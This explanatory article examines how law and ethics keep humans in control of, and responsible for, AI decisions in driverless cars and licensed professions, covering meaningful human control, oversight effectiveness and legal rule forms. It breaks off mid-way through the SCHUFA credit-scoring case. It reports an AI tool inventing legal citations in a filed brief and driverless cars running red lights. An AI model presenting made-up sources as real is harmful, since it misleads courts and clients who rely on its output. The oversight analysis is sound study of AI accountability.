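# Human Control and Final Responsibility for AI Decisions in Driving and the Licensed Professions

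## What it means to keep a human responsible for an AI decision

Many laws, professional codes and draft bills require a human to keep ultimate control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system and to bear final responsibility for what it does. These rules cover self-driving vehicles and the work of lawyers, doctors and other licensed professionals. Ultimate control means the legal and practical power to refuse, change or stop what an AI system decides or does. Final responsibility is the legal position of the person or company that must answer for an outcome and cannot pass that duty to the AI system. Someone can often have one without the other, though drafters tend to put both in the same sentence as if they always went together.

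In 2026 a motorist's dashboard camera in Dallas recorded a driverless Waymo taxi running a red light at a busy intersection and crossing moving traffic. Other drivers avoided it, and nobody reported an injury. Waymo said the light looked "heavily dimmed" from the right-turn lane, according to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*.

Lawyers in a federal court in Delaware filed a brief citing legal authorities that an AI tool had made up. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was the local counsel, who files for colleagues based elsewhere. He said that he had received the document at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

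Any of the three lawyers could have prevented the Delaware error, because looking up a citation takes minutes and the brief could not reach the judge until a lawyer filed it. The Dallas case is harder, because a passenger in the back seat has no brake pedal. The people with real influence over what the car did at that junction were the engineers who trained and tested the software and the managers who judged it ready for the city, and they had finished their work before the car set off. Waymo also has remote staff who can help a vehicle in difficulty, but they can make errors too, and one serious Waymo incident turned out to be a remote operator's mistake.

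The lawyers are responsible for the brief, and under Texas law the owner of the car or whoever holds the state's permission to operate it is responsible for the car.

### The power to stop and the duty to answer

In Texas, a vehicle's owner can bear final responsibility for a traffic violation they had no control over. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025), an engaged driving system counts as the vehicle's "operator", but any traffic citation goes to the owner or to the holder of the state authorisation. The owner can therefore be cited when the car runs a red light, even if they were asleep in another city at the time.

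Someone can also have the power to stop a vehicle without having to pay for the harm it causes. Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard". The department can stop the cars, but that does not make it pay when one of them hits something. Similarly, an employee in a remote centre may be able to order a vehicle to halt, but the employer usually pays if the order is a bad one.

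The Delaware local counsel is an intermediate case. He had the legal power to refuse to file, but very little time to use it. Holding him responsible doesn't give him more time on that brief, but it may well make him insist on an earlier draft of the next one. The best argument for assigning responsibility to someone who lacks control at the critical moment is that they may control earlier steps, such as the testing, the staffing or the deadline, and the prospect of being held responsible gives them a reason to handle those steps properly. If they control nothing at any stage, the rule does little more than provide someone to blame.

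### Four kinds of legal responsibility

"Answering for" an outcome can mean four different things in law, and a single event can set off several of them.

Criminal responsibility means that the state prosecutes and a court punishes. Serious offences usually require a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, which prosecutors will struggle to find when a car has no driver. Lesser offences often don't require one. In Texas, running driverless vehicles commercially without authorisation is a misdemeanour, each day counts as a separate offence, and the statute provides for punishing companies as well as individuals. Traffic violations are the least serious, treated as petty crimes in some US states and civil infractions in others, but even traffic tickets are hard to apply to driverless cars. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes police and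 state governments still working out how to punish the companies.

Regulatory responsibility means that a permit holder answers to the agency that grants the permit. The agency can restrict, suspend or withdraw permission without waiting for a victim to sue or proving anyone's state of mind. California's freeway ban is an example. Such action can also hurt the permit holder far more than a ticket, since it applies to the whole fleet at once.

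Civil responsibility, or liability, means having to compensate the injured person. The victim sues and must normally show that the defendant was careless or, in a product liability claim, that the product was defective. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, and an insurer often pays. For this reason, Texas requires driverless vehicles to carry liability insurance or an equivalent.

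Professional disciplinary responsibility applies only to people with a professional licence. The licensing body can reprimand them, suspend them or end their right to practise. Discipline is meant to protect future clients and patients, so a lawyer may face it even where nobody lost money. It is separate from the sanctions a judge can impose for misconduct in a case. Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) covers an employment appeal in which the court penalised a lawyer over fake citations and also referred the lawyer for possible discipline.

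All four need a "person" to act against. In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, and companies have long qualified. A company owns property, signs contracts, holds permits and buys insurance, so a court can fine it and a victim can sue it. It can't go to prison, but the people who run it will change what they do to avoid paying, which is the main purpose of holding it liable.

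Present law gives no AI system that standing. An AI system owns nothing that a court could seize, and punishment neither hurts it nor teaches it anything. The Texas label "operator" doesn't change this, because it settles whose driving the traffic code applies to, but the ticket goes to a person. After a Waymo drove into oncoming traffic and through a red light in Phoenix, police wrote "unable to issue citation to computer" in their dispatch notes, as quoted in flyingpenguin's polemical blog post *Waymo is Murder*.

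A legislature could make an AI system a legal person, as legislatures have done with companies. But unless it also required the system to hold money, victims would win judgments they could not collect, and the firm that built the system would escape liability. The drafters of a bill that requires a responsible "human" must also decide whether a company qualifies, because the party answerable for the Dallas car is most likely a company.

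### Meaningful human control and the responsibility gap

"Meaningful human control" is the usual term for control by people who can understand, influence and answer for what a system does, as opposed to a nominal human presence. The phrase goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on UK weapons policy by the British campaign group Article 36. Ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control, while a defence ministry doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" for a drone to fire based on its own sensors. Article 36 objected that some human always sets a machine's parameters, so a promise of human control rules out almost nothing. It asked for control over each individual attack, with adequate information for the operator, a positive human action to begin the attack, and accountability for those who assess the information and carry the attack out. A later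 briefing, Article 36 (2015), said control had to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the phrase was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons by 2014. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a general theory of meaningful human control with two conditions, tracking and tracing, which later writers applied to cars and other civilian systems. But UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed people using the phrase without the words "individual attacks", so that it could mean control over a weapon, over some of its functions or over each strike. Civilian rules have the same ambiguity, since control over a system and control over each of its decisions are very different demands. Liu and Xu find that there is still no universally accepted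 definition.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts, deciding freely and having alternatives to choose from. With ordinary machines, the operator is responsible as long as the machine works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes. The instructions, whether written or implied, transfer control from the manufacturer to the user because the user then knows what to expect.

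Responsibility is hard to hand over to the operator of a machine that learns. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that steers using stored pictures of the ground it has covered and estimates of how hard each stretch was to cross. It drives into a hole, though the operator gave no such command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the rover acted on experience it gathered after landing. Neither person had enough control to be fairly blamed. Society can either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, where a system causes harm and nobody seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility.

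In a footnote, Matthias rejects the obvious solution of having a human expert supervise the machine. The footnote gives the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, intended for places with no senior pathologist. If an expert were available to supervise every such system, the systems would be unnecessary. Elsewhere in the paper, Matthias adds that supervision fails when the machine has better information than the supervisor or works too fast for a person to supervise.

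This is a serious objection to any rule that relies on a supervising human, but it applies more strongly to some cases than others. A lawyer who drafts with AI is the expert and can check the output, so there was no gap in the Delaware case. The driverless car is much closer to what Matthias had in mind, but it is not a perfect match, because the rover kept learning after release, whereas driving systems and chatbots mostly learn before release and change when the company ships an update. The company therefore has more control than the rover's programmer had. It still cannot predict every output, and after an accident it may struggle to explain one, because the more complex a system is, the harder it is to account for what went wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* discusses this difficulty alongside the gap itself.

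Matthias also does not distinguish moral from legal responsibility. Unlike morality, the law can name a party to pay whether or not it was at fault, as Texas does with its citations. This closes the gap legally, but Matthias would still ask whether it is just to hold people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control. The answer probably depends on how much the named party earns from the machine and how much it could have done beforehand.

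### Levels of driving automation

How much a person in a car can control depends on how much of the driving the car does itself. The standard scale of driving automation, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the vehicle does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, one of the two | Does the rest and watches the road |
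| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road throughout, ready to correct at once |
| 3 | Does all of the driving under set conditions | May stop watching, but must resume driving when the vehicle asks |
| 4 | Does all of the driving under set conditions and can reach a safe stop alone | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Does all of the driving wherever a human could | Nothing |

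The most important legal distinction is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the system provides driver assistance, and a human driver must watch the road the whole time. From level 3, an automated driving system does all of the driving under set conditions with no human watching the road. Texas's statutory definition of an automated driving system covers levels 3, 4 and 5.

Drivers can find it hard to tell level 2 from higher levels of automation, because a good level 2 system also changes lanes and stops at lights. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with the feature sold as "Full Self-Driving". Six reports described cars that entered junctions on red with the feature in use and hit other vehicles, and four of those crashes injured people, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua news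 agency story. Tesla says a driver must supervise the feature. Waymo filed a crash report after one of its level 4 cars also moved off against a red light, in San Francisco in January 2024. A moped rider braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car, without touching it. NHTSA's *Report 30270-6981* (2024) lists the driver type as "None", so the Waymo had nobody aboard whose job was to catch the mistake, as the Teslas did.

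The upper levels also have unclear boundaries. A level 4 vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe stop, but people disagree about what counts as safe. When Waymo cars halted in junctions and traffic lanes during a San Francisco power cut, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this showed the standard needs a minimum requirement for such stops. In Smith's view, a system waiting for remote help belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches an adequate stop in the meantime.

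### Regulated professions

A regulated profession, such as law or medicine, is one that only licensed people may practise, under a body that can discipline them. The licence belongs to a named person who has met the entry requirements and accepted a code of conduct, and who can lose it. So someone is already responsible for the work before anyone uses an AI tool. A sign-off is a named professional's recorded approval of work. A lawyer who gives one accepts responsibility for the work, whether a trainee or a chatbot wrote the draft.

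Unlike a professional licence, a driving licence only permits an activity. No professional body oversees ordinary motorists, and legislatures have found the licence easy to do without. Texas used to deem the automated driving system itself "licensed to operate the vehicle". The current text, which Counsel Stack's *Vehicle Operators* (2026) dates to September 2025, drops that legal fiction and requires no licence for a driverless vehicle while the system is engaged. A legislature that wanted AI to practise law would have to replace much more, because the code of conduct, the duties to clients and the disciplinary body all presuppose a human member.

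### Approving and monitoring

The Delaware lawyers and the driver of a level 2 car were both in charge of a machine's output, but the lawyers' job was to approve it and the driver's was to monitor it. Nothing reaches the court until a human acts, whereas a car with driver assistance carries on unless a human steps in. Writers on autonomous weapons call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". Human oversight, the supervision of a running system by people able to step in, is a human-on-the-loop arrangement.

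A brief stays unfiled when the lawyer stops paying attention, but a car keeps moving when its driver does. The lawyer can also spend an afternoon checking a doubtful citation, while the driver may have only a second or two to react. Approval is still not safe in itself, because a lawyer who files a brief without reading it is doing little more than the button-pressing that Article 36 criticized.

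Liu and Xu would let the stakes decide which of the two a rule should demand. AI may handle routine, low-risk tasks alone, humans supervise its proposals in medium-risk tasks such as content moderation, and humans make the final determination where the risk is high, as with surgical robots. They add that the human's choice must take effect, so a physician who disputes a diagnosis must be able to change it, and the system must then use the changed version. This works well for decisions that can wait, but driving is high-risk and no one can approve each movement of a steering wheel at motorway speed. If the law made every dangerous choice on the road a reserved decision, one that only a human may make, it would in effect ban driverless cars. In a law office, by contrast, a rule that required only monitoring would let lawyers file briefs without reading them.

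## Defining human control so that it can be checked

A definition of human control is only useful to an inspector or a court if some systems fail it. Article 36 complained that a bare promise of human control does not meet this condition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes two ways a person can be present without being in control. They may lack the information or the options to affect what matters, or they may have plenty of influence without really understanding what the machine can do. The paper's account of what is missing in these cases is based on a theory about people acting without machines.

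### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out that theory in 1998, as part of the debate on free will. They are compatibilists: they think people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes. This view suits automation because it doesn't base responsibility on a special human power that would be lost as soon as a machine made part of the decision.

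Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. A person has this control only if the mechanism behind the action, meaning the process of deciding that led to it, meets two conditions.

The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, it would recognise a strong reason to act or to hold back and produce the fitting action. The mechanism fails this condition in an agoraphobic person who sees someone in trouble on the street, accepts that they ought to help and still cannot go outside.

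The mechanism must also be the agent's own, which rules out brainwashing and manipulation. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means they see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects, and they have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on a random method, and can't use the coin toss as an excuse afterwards.

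Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism that leads to a decision. If a driver and steering software together determine where a car goes, an inspector can still check the process that led to the result against both conditions.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the condition about reasons "tracking". A system meets it, and so can be under meaningful human control, only if it is demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which you know something only if you would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. Applied to a system, tracking requires it to register the relevant facts and its behaviour to follow the relevant people's reasons, so that a change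 in either would change what it does.

A good record therefore doesn't prove tracking. One image classifier was trained to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new photographs without a mistake. But most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the software had learned to detect the snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The ownership condition becomes tracing. Somewhere in the design or use of the system there must be at least one human who

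- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects, given their role.

The same person has to meet both parts at the same time, but need not be in control at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. With machines, responsibility can also trace back to other people. Pilots ought to check beforehand whether the cockpit's automatic systems will let them do their duty in an emergency, and a pilot who skips the check may be responsible for what follows. If the designers made the check impossible, they may be responsible instead.

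### A partly automated car and a drafted medical report

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that can usually complete a whole trip without help. The driver must stay alert but may take their hands off the wheel. The car does not check whether the driver is paying attention, and the manufacturer's advertising emphasizes the autonomous features. Suppose the software fails to detect a motorcyclist and steers towards the rider.

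The software has failed to track an obvious reason, but the theory applies the tracking condition to the driver and the car together. If the driver corrects the steering in time, they have together responded to the reason. Whether this model of car meets the condition therefore depends on how often real drivers would make that correction.

The tracing condition requires someone who knows that the software misses motorcyclists and accepts that they will answer for it. A driver who believed the advertising doesn't meet the first requirement, and an engineer who knows about the flaw but thinks supervision is entirely the driver's responsibility doesn't meet the second. A driver who knows about the flaw, accepts responsibility and sets off anyway meets both. Tracking can still fail in that case if the car gives no warning and nobody could react fast enough.

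The opposite can happen when software drafts reports on chest X-rays and a radiologist signs them. Suppose the drafts are accurate and change when the lungs look different, so tracking holds. (It would fail if the software had learned to recognise the portable scanner that hospitals use for their sickest patients, as in the snow example.) But the radiologist signs without reading, believing that the developer tested the software on every disease the clinic sees. The developer knows that it didn't, and assumes that the radiologist reads every draft. Each has only half of what tracing requires, so that condition fails even though the reports are accurate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and count it as a responsibility gap.

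### Looking at the overseer instead

Tracing is hard to check because it can lead to anyone from the programmer to the user. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start with the person whose job is to supervise the system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and define an overseer as effective if and only if that person meets four conditions.

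*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button for this, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking. A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, does not count. An option still counts if it is unattractive, like halting a whole production line.

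*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The overseer doesn't need to know much else.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Drugs, lack of sleep and the job itself can take this ability away. If supervising a fleet of automated vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight is ineffective, however conscientious the staff are.

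*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. An overseer who is lazy, malicious or torn between two roles can fail this condition while meeting the other three. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must prevent unfair selection and also invite only the best candidates. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict.

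The first three conditions together make up moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues sum up the definition as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". Most people would agree that an overseer who could have prevented an accident but didn't care to was ineffective and still morally responsible. They add that their definition can't serve as a blueprint for legal responsibility, which varies too much between fields and countries.

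The conditions probably affect one another. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than those who had a choice. If that holds outside the laboratory, an employer who takes away an overseer's power to intervene may also make the overseer less attentive to the facts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which drew on workshops about designing oversight jobs, argues that designers can't stop a person with bad intentions from taking the job, but can make good intentions more likely by making the job satisfying.

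Holding overseers accountable may make them more careful, because they expect to have to explain their decisions. But if they must file a report whenever they overrule the system, and never when they accept its output, they may let an error stand because accepting the output is easier to defend.

### Four properties an engineer can build

An engineer can't do much with the instruction to track moral reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, including van den Hoven, tried to turn tracking and tracing into system properties that people can design and inspect.

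1. The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain* and stays inside it. Car makers already define an operational design domain, the set of conditions (road type, weather, traffic) in which the automation can work. The moral version adds where it ought to work. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but it shouldn't.
2. The humans and the AI have *compatible representations* of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is doing what. The dangerous failure is a driver who thinks the car is steering while the car's software has handed control to the driver.
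3. The humans have *ability and authority* to match their responsibility.
4. There are *explicit links* between what the AI does and the decisions of people who know they are responsible. The forward link means that whoever makes a morally significant decision about the design or use of the system is aware of their responsibility at the time. The backward link means that, given any outcome, an investigator can readily find the human decisions that led to it, which requires people to log those decisions.

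The third property comes from earlier work on human–machine cooperation, and it amounts to an ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. A manager who has the final say over who gets hired, but signs off an AI system's recommendations without assessing anyone, has full authority over hiring but little ability to control it. Ability includes skill, tools and time, so a car that alerts its driver at the last second reduces even an excellent driver's ability to control it. The usual legal response to automation is to declare the human responsible and change nothing else. By this rule, the law should first make sure the human has the ability and authority to control the outcome, and only then assign responsibility.

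The first property is the hardest to check. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that its boundaries will stay blurred, because people disagree about morals and moral reasons are hard to measure. They want humans to be aware of this and to decide when a system should leave its domain, or whether anyone should use it at all. This is sensible advice for a design team, but it gives an inspector little to check.

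### Three objections

The phrase "meaningful human control" may have too many meanings to legislate. Liu and Xu summarise a 2024 paper in which Robbins examines the phrase word by word to show how much each word can cover. Liu and Xu also report complaints that the idea is too unclear to use directly in policy or legislation, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness of their own definition on the grounds that overseers of a factory robot and of an admissions tool need different powers. They therefore use the word "sufficient" and leave the amount to the context, without specifying how much is enough.

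That defence works for a general theory and for technical standards, which experts can fill in field by field. It is much weaker for a statute that punishes people, because they need to know beforehand what the law requires. A drafter can avoid most of the problem by using the phrase only in the statement of purpose and writing the underlying conditions into the duties. Robbins's objection would then apply only to the phrase, and the conditions would have to be justified separately.

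A second objection, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit, is that tracking does not specify whose reasons count. Their definition requires only that the reasons be human, so they may belong to a designer or a legislator as easily as to the user. They accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, because the weapon does what the commander wants. By the same logic, a clinic that tuned its software to report doubtful shadows so that it could sell more scans would have that software under meaningful human control. For cars, they propose that the automation should be able to follow all the public traffic rules and sometimes unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's personal reading of them. Medicine has no equally complete code for settling conflicts between what the patient, the doctor and the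 hospital want from a report.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds a deeper ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is whatever moves someone to act, such as the belief that it will rain. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, such as actual rain. Later work on tracking mostly treats reasons as the user's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because the theory of guidance control only makes sense with normative reasons. An addict, for example, acts on motivating reasons but can't respond to the good reasons for stopping.

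But if tracking concerns normative reasons, we can't use it to determine who is responsible. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a fact that is a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone in the same situation. The driver, the designer and the regulator all have the same reason to avoid a pedestrian, so knowing that the car responded to it doesn't show which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp gives defenders of the theory three options. They can deny that reasons are shared in this way, return to motivating reasons and find a new justification for the theory, or use tracing alone to determine who is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers the last. It is also the most convenient for law, since tracking then tests the machine against a standard that a public authority has set, and tracing is a separate inquiry into which people are responsible.

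The third objection is that control may be the wrong target. Patients and pedestrians mostly want fewer errors, and if a machine makes fewer than people do, a person with the power to overrule it may add some back. Sterz and colleagues report a version of this objection from critics of oversight, who argue that developers build many AI systems to outperform the same human experts who then supervise them. How often reviewers miss or introduce errors is an empirical question, but the objection would hold in principle even if they did fairly well.

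Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that an efficient system can achieve worthy goals without being under human control, much as someone acting under a powerful drug might happen to do the right thing. Their reply explains why nobody is responsible for the result, but not why a patient should prefer a responsible doctor to an accurate machine.

The wolf classifier suggests a better reply, which is that a reliability figure covers only the conditions in which it was measured. Somebody has to know what those conditions were, notice when they no longer hold and have the power to withdraw the system. That gives people control over the deployment but not over each decision. For single decisions, Sterz and colleagues point to a way of dividing the work in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. The machine proceeds alone if the set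 has one answer, and a human chooses if it has several. On some tasks, the pair was more accurate when the human had to choose from within the set. The objection therefore seems to hold against rules that let a person overrule a better machine at will, but not against rules that require someone to know when the machine is no longer better.

### Measuring whether drivers feel in control

Two studies from Delft in 2026 tried to measure parts of the theory. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers from the university, aged 23 to 36, in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car held 50 km/h by itself on a two-lane rural road, and the drivers could only steer. They had to overtake slower vehicles with oncoming traffic in the other lane.

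Each driver did one manual run and eight automated ones, each lasting under two minutes. In four of the automated runs, the driver and the automation steered together, both continuously applying force to the wheel (haptic shared control). In the other four, the automation steered until the driver applied more than a small force to the wheel, then stopped steering and resumed about a second after the driver let go (traded control). In every automated run, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no alert, and headed for a collision. The researchers had warned the drivers that the automation might make such mistakes and that they would have to intervene if it did.

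After each run, the drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. The researchers based most of the statements on the Delft group's properties, leaving out the moral operational design domain, which was the same in both modes.

With shared steering, drivers reacted to the failure faster, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and came less close to hitting the motorcyclist. The links between behaviour and feeling were much weaker. The team had predicted fifteen, and the data confirmed only one. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood them (coefficient −0.34, p = 0.001). The car was following a fixed path and did not actually understand any of the drivers.

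Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure also felt more in control (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014), the opposite of what would be expected. Complacency does not explain this well, because shared steering went with both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may feel more like control. They looked at many relationships in a small and uniform group, so the result may not hold up. If it does, asking drivers whether they were in control could mislead a court.

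The drivers also gave fairly high ratings for feeling responsible in both modes. Telling them that they were responsible was apparently enough to make them feel it, even though the system's limits may have made it harder to act on that responsibility. A legal duty can thus make people feel responsible without giving them any control. George and colleagues also warn that feeling in control doesn't show that the conditions for control are met.

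### Measuring whether a model responds to reasons

*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested the machine's side of human control using vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The model had to decide whether an automated car should overtake a cyclist it had been following for 24 seconds on an otherwise empty road with a double solid line. Overtaking was illegal, but most of the experts in an earlier study had recommended it. The team asked three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for a decision 30 times in each condition, with and without a list of 13 human considerations such as safety, legality, comfort and fairness. Some prompts also told the model to reason step by step or to compare the two options.

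| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list of reasons | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| List of reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| List, with step-by-step reasoning | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| List, with a comparison of both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

*Decisions to overtake. Without the list, all three models stayed behind the cyclist in every run, whichever reasoning instruction they had.*

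So stated reasons changed the decision, at least in the larger models. The team then added an oncoming car and tested GPT-4.1 with the comparison prompt in 120 combinations of circumstances, running each 30 times. Raising the time to collision with the oncoming car from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds multiplied the odds of overtaking by about 20, and a vehicle waiting behind multiplied them by 3.8. A passenger in a hurry reduced the odds by 58%, although the team had expected an increase. The time already spent behind the cyclist made no significant difference.

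The largest effect came from asking the model to explain itself in a few sentences instead of at any length, which cut the odds of overtaking to about 1/67 of what they were. The length of an explanation doesn't make overtaking safer or more dangerous, so by Nozick's standard the model doesn't seem to be tracking a reason here. In an earlier check with the same model and prompt but no length limit, the model chose to overtake in 28 of 30 runs with an oncoming car and in only 23 of 30 on an empty road, which is hard to describe as tracking safety.

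Suryana and colleagues conclude that the responsiveness is real but uneven, and note that their method shows what a model decides but not how it reaches the decision. They also chose the prompt partly because its results agreed with the experts, which makes the 30 out of 30 result less impressive. GPT-4.1 was already an old model (the team left out newer ones because of cost and access), so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The method can still be applied to newer models, and an inspector could use it without access to the software's internals.

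The study's scores also depend on whose reasons count. Crossing the solid line is scored as the right answer because experts favoured it, but a legislature that wanted cars to obey every traffic rule would have given full marks to the models that never overtook.

### Six things to check

The accounts overlap enough to yield a working checklist of six items: knowledge, authority, motive, traceability, time and competence. Knowledge and authority correspond to Sterz and colleagues' epistemic access and causal power. Motive combines fitting intentions with the part of tracing that concerns accepting that one will answer for the effects, and traceability is the backward link in tracing. Time, which includes the ability to stay attentive, is a separate item because a lack of it can defeat both knowledge and authority. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because they hold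 that it comes down to knowing what to do and being able to do it, but the checklist includes it because an inspector can test it directly.

The same person has to pass all of the first five. If the developer has the knowledge but the user has the authority, nobody may be answerable, as happened with the X-ray reports. The answers should come from tests and records, because the simulator drivers were poor judges of their own control.

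| Item | Test question | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Can the person say where this system tends to fail, and what a failure would look like while it is happening? | The driver's idea of the car comes from the advertising |
| Time | Do ordinary people in this role notice, decide and act soon enough, even after hours in which nothing happened? | The alert comes at the last second |
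| Authority | When the person changes or stops the output, does the change take effect? | The organisation ignores objections by default |
| Competence | Has the person recently caught planted errors of the kind that matter, on this system? | A licence for the task, but no practice with the tool |
| Motive | Does the person know that they will answer for the result, and can they step in without losing by it? | Overruling the system needs a written report and accepting its output does not |
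| Traceability | Starting from one harmful output, can an outsider find the people whose decisions led to it and what they knew? | Each team believed that another was responsible |

The radiologist who signs drafts without reading them may well have the authority and the competence, but fails on knowledge. The well-informed driver whose car gives no warning passes on knowledge and motive but fails on time. An inspector could find both failures before anyone was harmed. But all six questions are about people, and a badly designed machine could pass them as long as its overseer caught every mistake, so the machine needs its own tracking test.

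## Choosing the legal form of a human-control rule

The law must put a person in charge of something before an inspector can check whether that person had enough knowledge or time. A drafter has four main ways to do this. The law can forbid AI from making a decision, which makes it a reserved decision. It can let AI propose a decision and require a human to approve it. It can let the system act while a human monitors it and can stop it. Or it can name a company that must answer for the outcome, without requiring live human control.

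| Form of rule | What the human does | Where it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Makes the decision, with AI as an aid at most | Rare, grave decisions that can wait, such as a prison sentence | Gives up whatever the machine does better |
| Approval | Confirms or changes each proposal before it takes effect | Documents and decisions that can wait for minutes or days | Staff time on every case |
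| Monitoring | Watches the running system and can stop it | Processes that show warning signs early enough for a person to act | Long idle watching and late reactions |
| Named company | Nothing, while the system runs | Fast, frequent decisions whose harm money can repair | Works mainly after the harm |

Most statutes mix these forms, and in practice a rule can turn into a weaker one without anyone amending it. For example, a ban on machine decisions becomes an approval rule if the official who is supposed to decide starts every case from the machine's answer.

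### Forbidding AI to make the decision

The case for a ban is strongest when a decision takes away someone's liberty, children or livelihood. The person affected can argue with a human who has to give reasons, and that human can be disciplined for deciding badly. But a ban gives up any advantage the machine has in speed or accuracy, and the loss is greatest where qualified humans are scarce, as in Matthias's example of a clinic with no senior pathologist.

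The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

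The word "solely" is the weak point. A bank could buy credit scores, have an employee refuse every applicant below a cutoff, and say that a human had decided. The company that calculated the scores could say it had only supplied information.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with that second argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. When the data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against the agency, she sued the authority. The German court then asked the EU court whether the score itself could be a decision under Article 22.

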